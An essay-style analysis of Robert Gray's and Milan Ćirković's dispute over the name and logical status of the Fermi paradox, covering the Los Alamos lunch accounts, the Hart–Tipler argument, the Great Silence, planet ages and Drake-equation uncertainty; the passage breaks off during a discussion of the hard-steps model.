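# Milan Ćirković's reply to Robert Gray on whether the Fermi paradox is a real problem

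## Where did the Fermi paradox get its name, and does the name matter?

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the reasons for expecting many technological civilizations in the Galaxy and the lack of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico in 1950. In the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), astronomers look for radio signals, laser flashes or other traces of technology from beyond Earth. The paradox matters to SETI because anyone who takes the lack of signs as proof that humanity is alone will see little point in searching.

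In March 2015 the journal *Astrobiology* published *The Fermi Paradox Is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* by Robert Gray, a Chicago data analyst who spent decades as an independent SETI searcher. Gray argued that Fermi never held the view now attached to his name, that it belongs to the astronomer Michael Hart and the physicist Frank Tipler, and that it contains no valid paradox. The view, which Gray called the Hart–Tipler argument, is that extraterrestrial civilizations do not exist, because if they did, they would have spread through the Galaxy and reached Earth, and they are not here.

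Milan Ćirković, of the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, replied in the same journal a year later with *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016). He argued that the history of a concept's name has no bearing on the standing of the concept. He also argued that Fermi's puzzle extends easily to the "Great Silence", the absence of any detectable trace of other civilizations, and that there is no reason to separate the two. Finally, he held that recent advances in astrobiology had made the problem more serious.

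### The lunch at Los Alamos

Fermi published nothing on extraterrestrial life, so the evidence for his views comes from other people's memories. Eric Jones, a Los Alamos scientist, collected letters recording those memories in 1984, thirty years after Fermi's death, and printed them in full in *Where Is Everybody?* (1985). People had already embellished the story. In the popular book *Toward Distant Suns*, Heppenheimer (1979) set it at a dinner party in 1943. In the version Jones had heard, Fermi did a quick calculation and said, "If you are right, then where is everybody?"

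Three of Fermi's companions, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, were still alive. Konopinski remembered that on the walk to lunch the group talked about flying saucers and a New Yorker cartoon in which little green men carried off the city's trash cans. Fermi called this a very reasonable theory, since it explained both the saucer reports and the missing cans. The cartoon appeared on 20 May 1950, so Jones dated the lunch to that summer, though York had thought 1951 more likely. Teller recalled that Fermi asked him how likely it was that clear evidence of an object moving faster than light would appear within ten years. Teller said one in a million, and Fermi said ten percent. Later, at the table, Fermi asked his question in the middle of a conversation about something else. Everyone laughed and understood that he meant extraterrestrials. Teller did not think much came of the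 question, except perhaps a remark that the next inhabited place may be very far away.

York remembered more, and wrote in his letter that Fermi followed the question with calculations. Fermi estimated the probability of earthlike planets, of life on such a planet and of humans once there was life, and then the likely rise and duration of high technology. He concluded that we "ought to have been visited long ago and many times over". York also recalled some reasons Fermi gave for the lack of visitors. Interstellar flight might be impossible, or always judged not worth the effort, or technological civilizations might not last long enough to manage it. York warned, "I am much hazier about these last remarks so you should probably discount them."

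Gray quoted only the part of York's letter that gives the reasons. His excerpt begins just after the calculation, which York remembered better, and stops just before York's warning to Jones to discount the reasons. The omission matters because Gray wrote that none of the three men reported Fermi as suggesting that the absence of extraterrestrials was a paradox. York did not use that word, but he reported the conflict it describes, between Fermi's calculation that visitors should have come many times over and the fact that none have. The full letter also fits poorly with Gray's proposal to call the remark "Fermi's question about the feasibility of interstellar travel", because in York's account Fermi first expected visits and then raised doubts about travel as one of several possible explanations for their absence.

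The letter supports Gray on another point. In it, Fermi never doubts that other civilizations exist or have existed, and each of the reasons York lists is compatible with that. If York remembered correctly, Fermi stated the puzzle without drawing Hart's conclusion.

There are reasons to doubt York's account. He was the only witness to the calculation, and he was writing 34 years later. His letter was also not independent testimony, because Jones had described the current legend to him, including the quick calculation, and had enclosed Teller's reply. (Konopinski received both of the other letters before he wrote his own.) The steps York listed resemble the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961 to estimate the number of civilizations factor by factor. Jones took the resemblance as a sign that Fermi had anticipated Drake, but York may just as well have filled a gap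 in his memory with an argument he had met since.

Ćirković did not use the missing sentence. In a footnote, he relied on the quotations in Gray's paper and read both Teller and York as saying that extraterrestrials are thinly spread in space and time. He also took York to mean that civilizations don't travel mainly because they are short-lived, which would imply that longer-lived ones would travel. This reading is strained, because York joined his alternatives with "or", and the first is that interstellar flight is impossible. The calculation would have supported Ćirković's case much better, though he mainly argued that the exact content of the remarks is unknown and irrelevant.

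Ćirković was less careful about this later. In *Our Attitude Toward Aliens Proves We Still Think We're Special* (2018), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, he says Fermi reasoned that a species moving at 1 percent of the speed of light would need about 10 million years to cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide, so somebody should have colonized it by now. None of the three letters contains this argument. Hart published this kind of argument in 1975, and attributing it to Fermi is just what Gray had complained about.

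### From a question to a "paradox"

The puzzle predates Fermi's lunch conversation. In the 1930s, the Russian rocketry pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky noted that if other beings existed, they should have visited Earth or given some sign of themselves. He decided that the time for a visit had not yet come and that our means were too weak to detect any signs. Fermi's question reached print in 1963, when the astronomer Carl Sagan gave it in a footnote as "Where are they?" and dated it to the Second World War. For another decade, no one is known to have called it a paradox.

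Hart's 1975 paper turned the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth into an argument. He sorted the possible explanations into four groups: physical obstacles such as the infeasibility of interstellar travel, a choice by the extraterrestrials not to come, a lack of time to get here, and past visits that left no trace we can see now. He rejected all four. Since a migration would fill the Galaxy in a few million years, a short time compared with the Galaxy's age, he concluded that no other civilization exists in it. He added that an extensive search for radio messages was "probably a waste of time and money".

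In 1980 Tipler extended the argument by replacing Hart's colonists with self-replicating machines of roughly human intelligence. Each machine would travel to a star, build copies of itself from local material and send them onward. He calculated that, with present-day rockets, such machines could explore or colonize the Galaxy in less than 300 million years. Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, explained that using machines avoids the cost of supporting living crews and the fragility of their bodies. By 1981 Tipler had concluded that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the universe, not just in the Galaxy.

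Also in 1975, David Viewing published an argument that likewise assumed interstellar travel and colonization. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, credits Viewing as the first to make the paradox explicit, and quotes the passage in which he wrote that all our logic assures us that we are not unique and "that they must be there. And yet we do not see them." Viewing called this "the paradox". Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, gives Viewing the same credit, following the physicist Stephen Webb's book on the subject.

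The earliest printed use of "Fermi paradox" that Gray found is in a March 1977 paper by David Stephenson. Gray also found the phrase in none of the titles in a SETI bibliography of 1,488 references that ran to February 1977. Stephenson told Gray he believed he had coined it for publication. People already used "paradox" in conversation for the difficulties facing SETI, and they often mentioned Sagan's story about Fermi. Stephenson put the phrase in single quotation marks as an apology for applying a short label to "a large and indistinct field of conjecture". A conference session took the phrase as its subject in April 1977, and it was common by the early 1980s.

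Gray inferred from this sequence that the paradox grew out of Hart's argument. The timing is suggestive, since the phrase appeared 27 years after Fermi's question but only two years after Hart's paper, and next to Hart's name. But in the sentence that Gray quotes, Stephenson called Hart's proposal the "first and simplest answer" to Fermi's paradox, so he was treating the paradox as the problem and Hart's proposal as one answer to it. Viewing's paper also suggests that the two are distinct, because he used the word "paradox" in the year of Hart's paper but concluded that extraterrestrials might well exist and that we should search for their probes as well as their signals. Gray mentioned Viewing's argument and its conclusion, but not his use of the word. He did concede a "slight difference" between the Hart–Tipler argument and the paradox, since a question allows answers other than "they do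 not exist". That difference is large for the dispute over the name. "Hart–Tipler argument" accurately describes what Hart and Tipler argued, but it is no better than "Fermi paradox" as a name for the puzzle they claimed to have solved.

Martin (2018), in *The Origin of the 'Fermi Paradox'*, found that the history of Fermi's question had become relatively straightforward, but the history of the paradox had not.

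### Why Gray wanted a different name

Others had objected to the name before Gray. The SETI researcher Charles Seeger called it "thoroughly misleading" in 1985, the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky reportedly preferred "Hart Paradox", and Webb suggested a name with four surnames. Gray added that the name does harm. In his view, it misrepresents Fermi, lends his authority to an argument he did not make, and deprives Hart and Tipler of credit. It may also have cost SETI its public funding.

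Gray's main evidence for the last point comes from 1981, when Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin cancelled NASA's SETI program for the following year, citing Tipler. Proxmire reasoned that beings with the technology to communicate between the stars would also have developed interstellar travel and would already be in our solar system. The program restarted at Sagan's urging, but Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada had it cancelled again in 1993, and Gray wrote that no US government funds had gone to searches since. He suggested that the paradox was "possibly contributing" to this lack of funding. *The Fermi Question* (2015), a sympathetic post on the interstellar flight site Centauri Dreams, repeated the Proxmire story and Gray's worry that the argument might keep funding low.

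The Proxmire episode shows that the Hart–Tipler argument did damage, but it is much weaker evidence that Fermi's name did, because Proxmire cited Tipler. The senator could have given the same speech if everyone had called the argument "Hart–Tipler" from the beginning. Gray quotes the historian Steven Dick on a crisis that undermined the foundation of SETI, and dates its start to about 1975, which by Gray's own reckoning was two years before the phrase "Fermi paradox" appeared in print. Hart had given his advice against radio searches under his own name. Gray offers no evidence that Bryan relied on the argument at all in 1993. The authority borrowed from Fermi's name may well have swayed people over the years without leaving a record, but Gray documents no decision in which it did.

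### Ćirković on misnomers

Ćirković replied that astronomy is full of wrong names that cause no trouble. Planetary nebulae, the shells of gas around dying stars, have nothing to do with planets. Astronomers call carbon, oxygen and sulphur "metals", though chemists do not. The lunar seas are dry, and the Hubble constant varies over time in most cosmological models. The closest parallel is Olbers' paradox, the puzzle of why the night sky is dark. Digges, Kepler, Halley and Cheseaux all had a better claim to it than Olbers. Ćirković added that studying the Fermi paradox through Fermi's lunchtime remarks would be like studying Lou Gehrig's disease through Gehrig's baseball career. He considered naming a matter for the history and administration of science, and asked whether calling the paradox "Hart's problem" would make us worry any less about what it can tell us about humanity's future.

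A misnamed problem can plainly still be a good one, but Gray did not quite argue otherwise. He argued separately that the idea is not Fermi's and that it is not a valid paradox, and the second argument does not rest on the first. Astronomers have long known that "planetary nebula" is a misnomer and still use it, which counts against Gray's claim that most people would agree that clearly mistaken and misleading terminology should be corrected.

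The examples are weaker against Gray's particular complaints. The term "planetary nebula" doesn't mislead anyone about what an eminent scientist thought on a disputed question, and legislators have no use for it. With the Olbers example, Ćirković in effect concedes Gray's complaint about credit, since it shows that astronomers sometimes name things after the wrong person and live with it. That attitude is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Hart and Tipler have received due credit. Ćirković also wrote that speculation about the motives of lawmakers "in a single country" cannot affect the intellectual value of research on the paradox. This is true, but Gray had not denied it; he was worried about research funding. A better reply would have been that Proxmire had cited Tipler, a fact reported in Gray's own paper.

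On the practical question, Ćirković agreed with Gray that nobody should treat the paradox as an argument against SETI, and he said that it stimulates original work in the field.

Ćirković was less fair in reporting what Gray wanted. He attributes to Gray the suggestion that the paradox "is not a 'real' problem or research subject", and he warned that accepting Gray's arguments would denigrate a literature of several thousand works. Gray's paper doesn't suggest this. Gray objected to the name, finding it difficult to see "any valid use for the phrase", and he called the underlying argument invalid, which is itself a position within the debate. He never said that people should stop studying why we see no extraterrestrials. His stated fear was that the label and the claim of a logical paradox would "inhibit funding and research".

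### After the exchange

Gray had taken his case to a wider public by the time Ćirković's reply was ready. Gray's *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox* (2016) came out on Scientific American's blog network on 29 January. Ćirković's paper cites only Gray's journal article, although it includes a web reference that he last checked on 1 March. Gray was blunter in the popular version, where he called the paradox a "myth", said that the mistake had inhibited the search, and called it "simply silly" to think that we should not look for intelligent life elsewhere because we see no aliens here. He quoted the same portion of York's letter, again without the calculation or the warning, and remarked that York seemed to have had the clearest memory of the three.

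Gray does not appear to have answered Ćirković in print, though he kept publishing until 2020, mostly on radio searches and the signals they might miss. Later writers have generally kept the old name. Costa-Leite (2022), in *Formalizing the Fermi paradox and combining consistent explanatory hypotheses*, sided with Ćirković and accused Gray of attacking a straw man by treating the Hart–Tipler argument as the paradox. Crawford mentioned Gray's criticism but used "Fermi paradox" anyway because the attribution has stuck.

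In the Nautilus essay of July 2018, Ćirković wrote that Astrobiology had recently adopted a policy of not considering manuscripts on Fermi's paradox, even short communications and book reviews. He cited this as an example of scientists downplaying and even censuring the subject. The claim rests on his word, and he gave neither the journal's reasons nor the date of the decision. If he was right, the journal, which had published both papers, would no longer have considered a rejoinder from Gray.

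## Is it a paradox?

Gray also claimed that the Fermi paradox is not a paradox. He used the word in its usual sense of a self-contradictory statement or a seemingly logical argument that ends in a contradiction. In his view, the Hart–Tipler argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*, a form of proof that refutes an assumption by deriving something false from it. Here the assumption is that other civilizations exist, and the false result is that they have reached Earth.

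A reductio and a paradox both start from premises that look acceptable and reach a conclusion that nobody accepts. They differ in whether anyone is willing to give up a premise. Hart gave up the premise that other civilizations exist, and so had a refutation of it. Viewing, who thought we had every reason to expect other civilizations, faced the same conflict and called it a paradox.

### Four assumptions

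Gray mainly objected that the colonization step is speculative. It assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the Galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the hundred billion or more colonized worlds, and that this situation would last for many millions or billions of years. Any of these might be false, he wrote, so an argument that assumes them "can not be valid".

That sentence conflates two charges, that the argument is invalid and that it is inconclusive. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Hart's conclusion follows once the four assumptions are included as premises, so the argument is valid. But Gray showed that nobody knows those premises to be true, so the argument doesn't prove anything about the Galaxy. Someone who gave each assumption an independent 80 percent chance of being true should give all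 four together only a 41 percent chance. Still, being inconclusive is a lesser fault than being invalid, and the puzzle may remain despite it.

In *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, Prantzos remarked that every paradox contains at least one invalid assumption. He then listed the assumptions behind the Fermi paradox, including that ours is not the only technological civilization in the Galaxy, that it is typical and so neither the first nor the most advanced, and that slightly more advanced civilizations can travel between the stars. On this view, finding a weak premise helps to solve the paradox and is no reason to deny that it exists.

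Gray's four assumptions are also not equally weak. He compared asserting the absence of extraterrestrials today with asserting the absence of dinosaurs two hundred years ago, before most of the evidence was found. The comparison works better for a brief visit or a buried probe than for settlement. Crawford points out that if another civilization had ever taken over Earth for its own purposes, we would not be here with our evolutionary history intact. If so, we have reason to rule out even a colony that died out long ago, and Hart's argument does not require a colony to have lasted until today.

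The assumption that interstellar travel is feasible is easier to challenge, and Gray relied on this weakness in his popular article in Scientific American. He wrote that "E.T. might exist elsewhere" does not contradict "E.T. is not here", because nobody knows that travel between the stars is possible. The two statements are compatible. They conflict only if civilizations elsewhere would have reached us by now, which is what Hart and Tipler argued.

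### The Great Silence

Ćirković replied that Gray had mistaken part of the problem for the whole, and he did not defend the four assumptions one by one. Following a 1983 review by the astrophysicist David Brin, he identified Fermi's paradox with the Great Silence, which he defined as a conflict between what we see and what we assume. We find no detectable sign of other civilizations in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. He held that this absence is incompatible with the existence of many civilizations that have the capacities we usually attribute to them. A visit to Earth would be a sign, but so would a radio signal or a huge engineering project around a distant star. The infeasibility of interstellar travel would explain why nobody has come, and Ćirković counted it as one possible solution among many.

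Ćirković's book *The Great Silence* (2018) distinguishes between versions of the problem. In Likavčan's (2025) summary in *The Grass of the Universe*, the "proto" version concerns the lack of extraterrestrial activity on Earth, the "weak" version extends this to the Solar System, and the "strong" version covers everything we can observe. Hart and Tipler used the weak version, and here Ćirković came close to agreeing with Gray. In *Velika tišina* (2020), the Serbian edition of the book, he concedes that the reasoning behind the weak version fails if interstellar travel is infeasible for physical or social reasons.

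Ćirković's wording of the strong version has changed. His 2009 review article, *Fermi's Paradox*, started from the absence of *detected* civilizations. The 2016 reply refers to a lack of *detectable* traces, and the 2018 book to a lack of any intentional activities or traces. Only the first is an observation. To conclude from it that there is nothing to detect, we need to know how thorough the searches have been.

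### The comparison with physics

Ćirković granted that the Great Silence is "not necessarily a purely logical paradox". He wrote that many paradoxes in physics are not purely logical either, and gave Olbers' paradox and Maxwell's demon as examples. Olbers' paradox assumes an infinite, unchanging universe with stars spread evenly through it. A star's apparent brightness falls with the square of its distance, but the number of stars at that distance grows by the same factor, so each shell of stars around us should send us as much light as the next. In theory the night sky should be bright, but we observe that it is dark. Maxwell's demon is a thought experiment that conflicts with a well-tested law, the second law of thermodynamics. An imaginary being sorts fast molecules from slow ones through a tiny door, and so appears to create a temperature difference without doing any work. Neither paradox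 is a contradiction in logic, but physicists learned a good deal from both.

This is a good answer to Gray's charge that the phrase asserts "a logical paradox where none exists". It also fits the definition in Ćirković's book, where a paradox is an apparently false conclusion reached by apparently sound reasoning from an apparently sound starting point. Gray's own definition included seemingly logical arguments that end in contradiction, so the two men disagreed less about the word than their titles suggest. *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI* (2019) recommends the milder term "Fermi problem", on the grounds that the matter involves a contradiction between propositions and not a logical paradox.

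The comparison with Olbers has a weakness. Anyone could calculate from the assumptions of the time how bright the sky ought to be, but no theory predicts how conspicuous the Galaxy's civilizations ought to be. Ćirković laments that astrobiology and SETI still have no general theory, and calls this the main reason the paradox is so far from being resolved. But without a theory it is also hard to say how badly the observations disagree with expectation. The radio astronomer Seeger made a related complaint in *Fermi Question, Fermi Paradox* in 1985. He wrote that a paradox needs a contradiction between some principle and an accepted belief. He accepted the principles that make life elsewhere likely, but found nothing solid to set against them, since "they are not here" only means that we have not noticed them.

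### The argument in symbols

A little notation makes the dispute easier to follow. Let *p* stand for "extraterrestrial civilizations exist" and *q* for "they are detectable". The Hart–Tipler argument, widened to any kind of trace, then runs:

- If *p*, then *q*.
- Not *q*.
- Therefore, not *p*.

This form of inference, *modus tollens*, is valid. Costa-Leite objected that it represents a solution to the paradox, not the paradox itself. For him, the paradox is holding three sentences at once: "if *p*, then *q*", "*p*" and "not *q*". The first two imply *q*, which contradicts the third, so at least one of the three must be false. Hart and Tipler reject *p*. Someone who believes that extraterrestrials are hiding rejects "if *p*, then *q*", and someone who thinks we have searched too little refuses to assert "not *q*". Gray doubted both the conditional and the observation, so his objection offers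 two candidate solutions to the problem.

Costa-Leite's treatment has its own flaws. He notes that something can be detectable without having been detected, yet he infers "not *q*" from the fact that nobody has detected extraterrestrials. This does not follow if *q* means "detectable". The evidence makes the set inconsistent only if *q* means "we would have detected them by now", and then "if *p*, then *q*" is a much stronger claim. He also argues that the zoo hypothesis, in which advanced civilizations deliberately leave us alone, solves nothing because it leaves the three sentences unchanged. But the hypothesis contradicts the conditional, so it meets his own requirement that a solution remove one of the sentences.

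Thirty years before Gray, Freitas (1985) objected in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* that the argument omits the word "probably". With the word restored, the premises are that if civilizations exist, they are probably here, and that if they are here, we probably observe them. The fact that we do not observe them does not then prove that they are absent, because a probable event can fail to happen. One can repair the form by treating "we probably observe them" as a single statement, but the argument then needs the premise that this statement is false, and Freitas held that nobody can determine whether it is. Costa-Leite replied that "probably" makes no difference to the logical form and that the repaired argument is valid. He was right about the form, but that does not answer Freitas's objection about the evidence for the premise.

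Freitas thought that probability theory could not help either, since we have no statistics on extraterrestrials. It can still show what a paradox would require. Read *q* as "we would have detected them by now", and leave false alarms aside. The probability of silence is then

1 − P(*p*) × P(*q* given *p*).

If both probabilities on the right are 99 percent, silence has a 2 percent chance, and anyone should find it startling. If *p* is only 50 percent likely, silence has at least an even chance, however easy civilizations are to detect. And if *p* is certain but we had only a 10 percent chance of detecting civilizations, we should expect silence nine times out of ten. Three inconsistent sentences are easy to construct on any subject. They should be called a paradox only if there are strong reasons for *p* and for "if *p*, then *q*", and those reasons do not depend on the silence.

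Costa-Leite admits that *p* is contentious, but in its favour he cites the size and age of the universe, the rise of a technological species on Earth, and the Drake equation with reasonable values. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) takes the scientific uncertainties into account and reaches the opposite view, that even before we look, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the Milky Way, or in the whole observable universe. If so, *p* lacks the support it needs.

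The conditional has critics too. In *Milan M. Ćirković*, a review of the book, the astronomer Wright (2018) objected that Ćirković asserts two questionable premises without justification: that some ancient civilizations would by now have grown until their industry dominated the Milky Way's energy budget, and that we could hardly have failed to notice. Wright added two solutions that he thought many SETI researchers would favour. Structures that enclose nearly all of a star's light may be rare for practical reasons, or the Galaxy may not be silent, since "we're just not listening".

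The strong version also requires that many other civilizations exist, not just one. CERN Courier's *The Great Silence* (2018), another review, notes that if we discovered one other civilization, we would still ask where all the others are. Costa-Leite's *p* should therefore read "many civilizations exist", which is harder to support. A single detection would then not settle the matter, contrary to what he says.

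### What a solution must satisfy

In 2009, Ćirković had spelled out the philosophical assumptions needed to derive a paradox from the age and size of the Galaxy and the absence of detected civilizations. Realism, in this context, means that the apparent silence is real and that no traces of extraterrestrials are hidden from us. Naturalism means that life and intelligence arise from natural causes. Copernicanism holds that Earth and its observers are typical of their kind, and gradualism that processes we see today also explain the past. Non-exclusivity is a preference for explanations with few independent causes. A nuclear war that destroys one civilization does not explain the absence of others, so a theory in which every civilization separately destroys itself requires the same accident to happen repeatedly. A gamma-ray burst that sterilizes much of the Galaxy would explain the absence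 of many civilizations with a single cause.

Ćirković's 2018 book sorts solutions by the assumption they drop. "Solipsist" solutions, such as the zoo hypothesis, drop realism, Rare-Earth solutions drop Copernicanism, and "neocatastrophic" solutions drop gradualism. A fourth family, the "logistic" solutions, appeals to physical, economic or metabolic limits on expansion.

Three reviewers of the book, writing in the journal *Acta Biotheoretica* in 2020, reconstructed this reasoning as a set of premises and matched 37 hypotheses with the premises they deny. Hypotheses that make intelligence rare all deny the same premise. Those in which civilizations die out or shut themselves away mostly deny another. The reviewers then checked each hypothesis against realism, Copernicanism, gradualism and non-exclusivity, and concluded that no plausible solution satisfies all four. Three of their rows give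 the pattern:

| Hypothesis | What it proposes | What it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Zoo | Advanced civilizations set our region aside so that young ones can develop undisturbed | Realism, non-exclusivity |
| Early filter | At least one early step towards intelligence is highly unlikely | Copernicanism |
| Self-destruction | All civilizations destroy themselves before we can detect them | Gradualism, non-exclusivity |

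The reviewers inferred that Ćirković should revise his standards. This is less surprising than it looks, because the standards are largely the same assumptions that produce the paradox. A hypothesis that kept all of them, and the observations too, would not resolve the conflict. The standards can therefore be used to compare solutions by which assumptions each one gives up, but not as a test that a solution must pass in full.

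If the requirements are at fault, the consequences depend on which one is dropped. The five hypotheses that make intelligence rare violate only Copernicanism, so anyone who relaxes it can accept an answer much like Hart's. Seven others violate only non-exclusivity, including the "hermit" hypothesis, in which civilizations never expand beyond their home systems or send messages. Dropping non-exclusivity would also allow a mixture in which some civilizations cannot travel, some do not care to, and some die early. This mixture is close to Gray's picture and is logically possible, but the difficulty is how many civilizations it would leave. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* points out that a mechanism that removed only 99 percent of civilizations would do little to explain the silence. It would leave ten thousand out of a million civilizations but probably none out of fifty, so the case for non-exclusivity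 is only as strong as the case for a crowded Galaxy.

### A rescue or a replacement?

Ćirković wrote that an argument becomes stronger when one makes it more general, but this is only half true of the Great Silence. Counting radio signals and distant engineering as well as visits gives a civilization more ways to reveal itself, so it becomes easier to believe that if other civilizations existed, there would be some sign of them. But it becomes harder to establish that there is no sign, because every kind must be absent. It is about as certain as anything in the debate that no one has colonized Earth, but far less certain that no civilization has left a trace anywhere in our past light cone.

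The wider version thus replaces the argument that Gray attacked. Gray's doubts about interstellar travel still count against Hart and Tipler, as Ćirković's concession about the weak version confirms. Ćirković fairly complained that Gray cited Brin's review without discussing the broader problem in it. But he did not entirely abandon the old argument himself. He said that the Great Silence need not involve interstellar travel at all, then listed a better understanding of such travel among the developments that make the problem worse.

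Gray touched on the wider problem once, when he considered the claim that extraterrestrials do not exist because we have not received their signals. He answered that an incomplete search cannot show that none exist. Ćirković did not respond to this remark, although he noted that surveys of other galaxies had found no civilization using energy on the scale of a whole galaxy.

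## Does the evidence make the silence surprising?

Ćirković's third claim against Gray was that recent discoveries have made the problem "more serious than ever". His list included thousands of planets around other stars, the early start of life on Earth, a better understanding of how life arises from chemistry, the growth of computing and new designs for interstellar travel. He still held this view in his 2018 book, according to a review in CERN Courier. But the silence is surprising only if many civilizations have probably arisen and we would probably have noticed them by now. Most of his list concerns whether they have arisen.

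### Older planets

Ćirković gave most weight to a 2001 estimate by the astronomer Charles Lineweaver, who combined the history of star formation with the build-up of heavy elements that rocky planets need. Lineweaver estimated that Earth-like planets began forming more than 9.2 billion years ago and have a median age of 6.4 ± 0.9 billion years. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. If life elsewhere develops at about the same pace as here, as Copernicanism suggests, other biospheres and civilizations should on average be about 1.9 billion years ahead of ours.

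A civilization would need about 1 to 100 million years to spread across the Galaxy, so the lead is 19 to 1,900 times as long as this colonization timescale. Even at the bottom of Lineweaver's error range, the lead would be a billion years, ten times the slowest estimate. Ćirković is right that, if such old civilizations exist, a lack of time does not explain why we see no sign of them.

Newer figures support the same conclusion. Crawford gives an average age of about 7 billion years for rocky planets in the Galaxy and a head start of 2.5 billion years over Earth, although one of the two studies he cites is again Lineweaver's. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) cites the star Kepler-444, which is about 11 billion years old and has five planets smaller than Earth.

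However, an old planet may no longer support life. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) cite models in which Earth's biosphere, or at least its land plants, will die out 1.0 to 1.9 billion years from now, when Earth will be 5.5 to 6.4 billion years old. On a planet that aged in the same way, this would have happened by Lineweaver's median age, so we could find evidence of its civilization today only if that civilization had moved elsewhere or left durable traces. Ćirković's average lead therefore applies only if civilizations or their works outlast the biospheres of their home planets.

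Ćirković later became more cautious about a related kind of reasoning. In *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time* (2019), he and Balbi argue that we cannot meaningfully call our epoch typical, because the universe keeps changing and there is no sound way to average over its history and future. This objection mostly does not apply to the planet-age argument, which compares planets that exist now. But that argument does assume that Earth took a typical time to produce technology, and Earth is the only case we have.

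### What the ages leave out

The larger gap in the argument is that it doesn't establish how likely life or technology is to arise on any one planet. Old planets provide only time and opportunities. Suppose the Galaxy has ten billion suitable planets. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a civilization, we should expect ten thousand civilizations. But if the chance is one in a million billion, we should expect none, however old the planets are.

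Extra time only modestly raises a planet's chance of producing a civilization. If a civilization depends on one unlikely event that could happen at any time, a planet 6.4 billion years old is about 1.4 times as likely to have produced one as a planet 4.5 billion years old. If it depends on five unlikely events in sequence, the chance grows roughly as the fifth power of the time, so the older planet is about six times as likely to have produced one. Neither factor matters much when estimates of the chance could be wrong by many powers of ten.

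The early start of life on Earth is weaker evidence about that chance than it seems, because observers would tend to find an early start in any case. If intelligence usually takes about 4 billion years to evolve after life begins, and a planet stays habitable for about 6 billion, then only planets where life began early will have observers. This holds whether life arises on most planets or on one in a trillion. Lineweaver and Tamara Davis argued in 2002 that the early start is still some evidence, and put the chance of life on planets like Earth at 13 percent or more, with 95 percent confidence. Their argument works only if life could have started much later on Earth and still left time for us to evolve.

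### Multiplying uncertain numbers

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute examined what follows from this ignorance. People who use the Drake equation usually pick a best guess for each factor and multiply the guesses together. This gives a single number of civilizations, with no indication of how uncertain the guesses were.

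The three researchers illustrate the problem with an invented galaxy of 100 billion stars, in which a civilization requires nine things to go right. We know only that each has a probability between 0 and 0.2. If we use the middle value, 0.1, for all nine, we expect one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in the galaxy, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if a computer repeatedly draws each probability at random from its range, the galaxy is empty in 21 percent of cases, because a few low draws are enough to bring the product of the probabilities close to zero. The average is still 100 civilizations, but a minority of very crowded galaxies accounts for most of it, and the median expected number is only about nine.

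For the real Galaxy, they chose ranges meant to reflect current scientific knowledge:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Suitable planets per system | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction of those on which life arises | From almost all to almost none, over dozens of powers of ten |
| Fraction of those with intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
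| Fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years a civilization stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

The result is a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. With a roughly even chance that there is nobody else in the Galaxy to hear, the silence is much less surprising than it would seem from the mean alone, which is about 27 million civilizations in the Galaxy.

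The weakest part of the calculation is the origin of life. The model assigns a probability of about one half to life arising on nearly every suitable planet, and spreads the remaining probability over ever lower rates. If we assume that life always arises, and keep the other ranges, the chance of fewer than one civilization in the Galaxy falls to about 10 percent. Being alone in the observable universe becomes practically impossible, because even the lowest values of all the other factors would leave one civilization per 100,000 galaxies. The 38 percent therefore depends entirely on how rare we allow life to be. Sandberg and his colleagues allow such low rates because the first self-copying molecule may have required a long and very improbable sequence of parts. But early chemistry may have had undiscovered catalysts or shortcuts that made life more likely to arise, though we do not know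 how much more likely.

Ćirković does not appear to have published a reply to the paper, although it thanks him for his input and he was affiliated with the same institute. His book of that year took nearly the opposite view. According to Wright, he held that astrobiology had narrowed the uncertainty in every term of the Drake equation so much that Rare Earth solutions had lost almost all credibility. This is fair for planets, where the two ranges in the table span only a factor of ten each, but much less convincing for life. In his reply to Gray, Ćirković cited growing confidence that life arose by natural chemistry, but a natural process can still be extremely rare.

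### Were the steps to intelligence improbable?

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence is rare even where life exists. He noted that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's 10-billion-year life, and saw no reason why the pace of evolution should match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually takes much longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do will tend to produce it late. Carter therefore concluded that our origin required one or two "hard steps", each improbable in the time available. Later writers proposed more, and popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans.

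Mills and colleagues question whether these steps were hard. Each seems to have happened only once, which biologists often take as a sign that a step was improbable. But other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace, or the first to succeed may have prevented others from doing so. Their example is an amoeba called *Paulinella*, which acquired photosynthetic bodies 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done something similar. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out more than half a billion years ago, we would probably still believe that photosynthetic bodies had been acquired only once.

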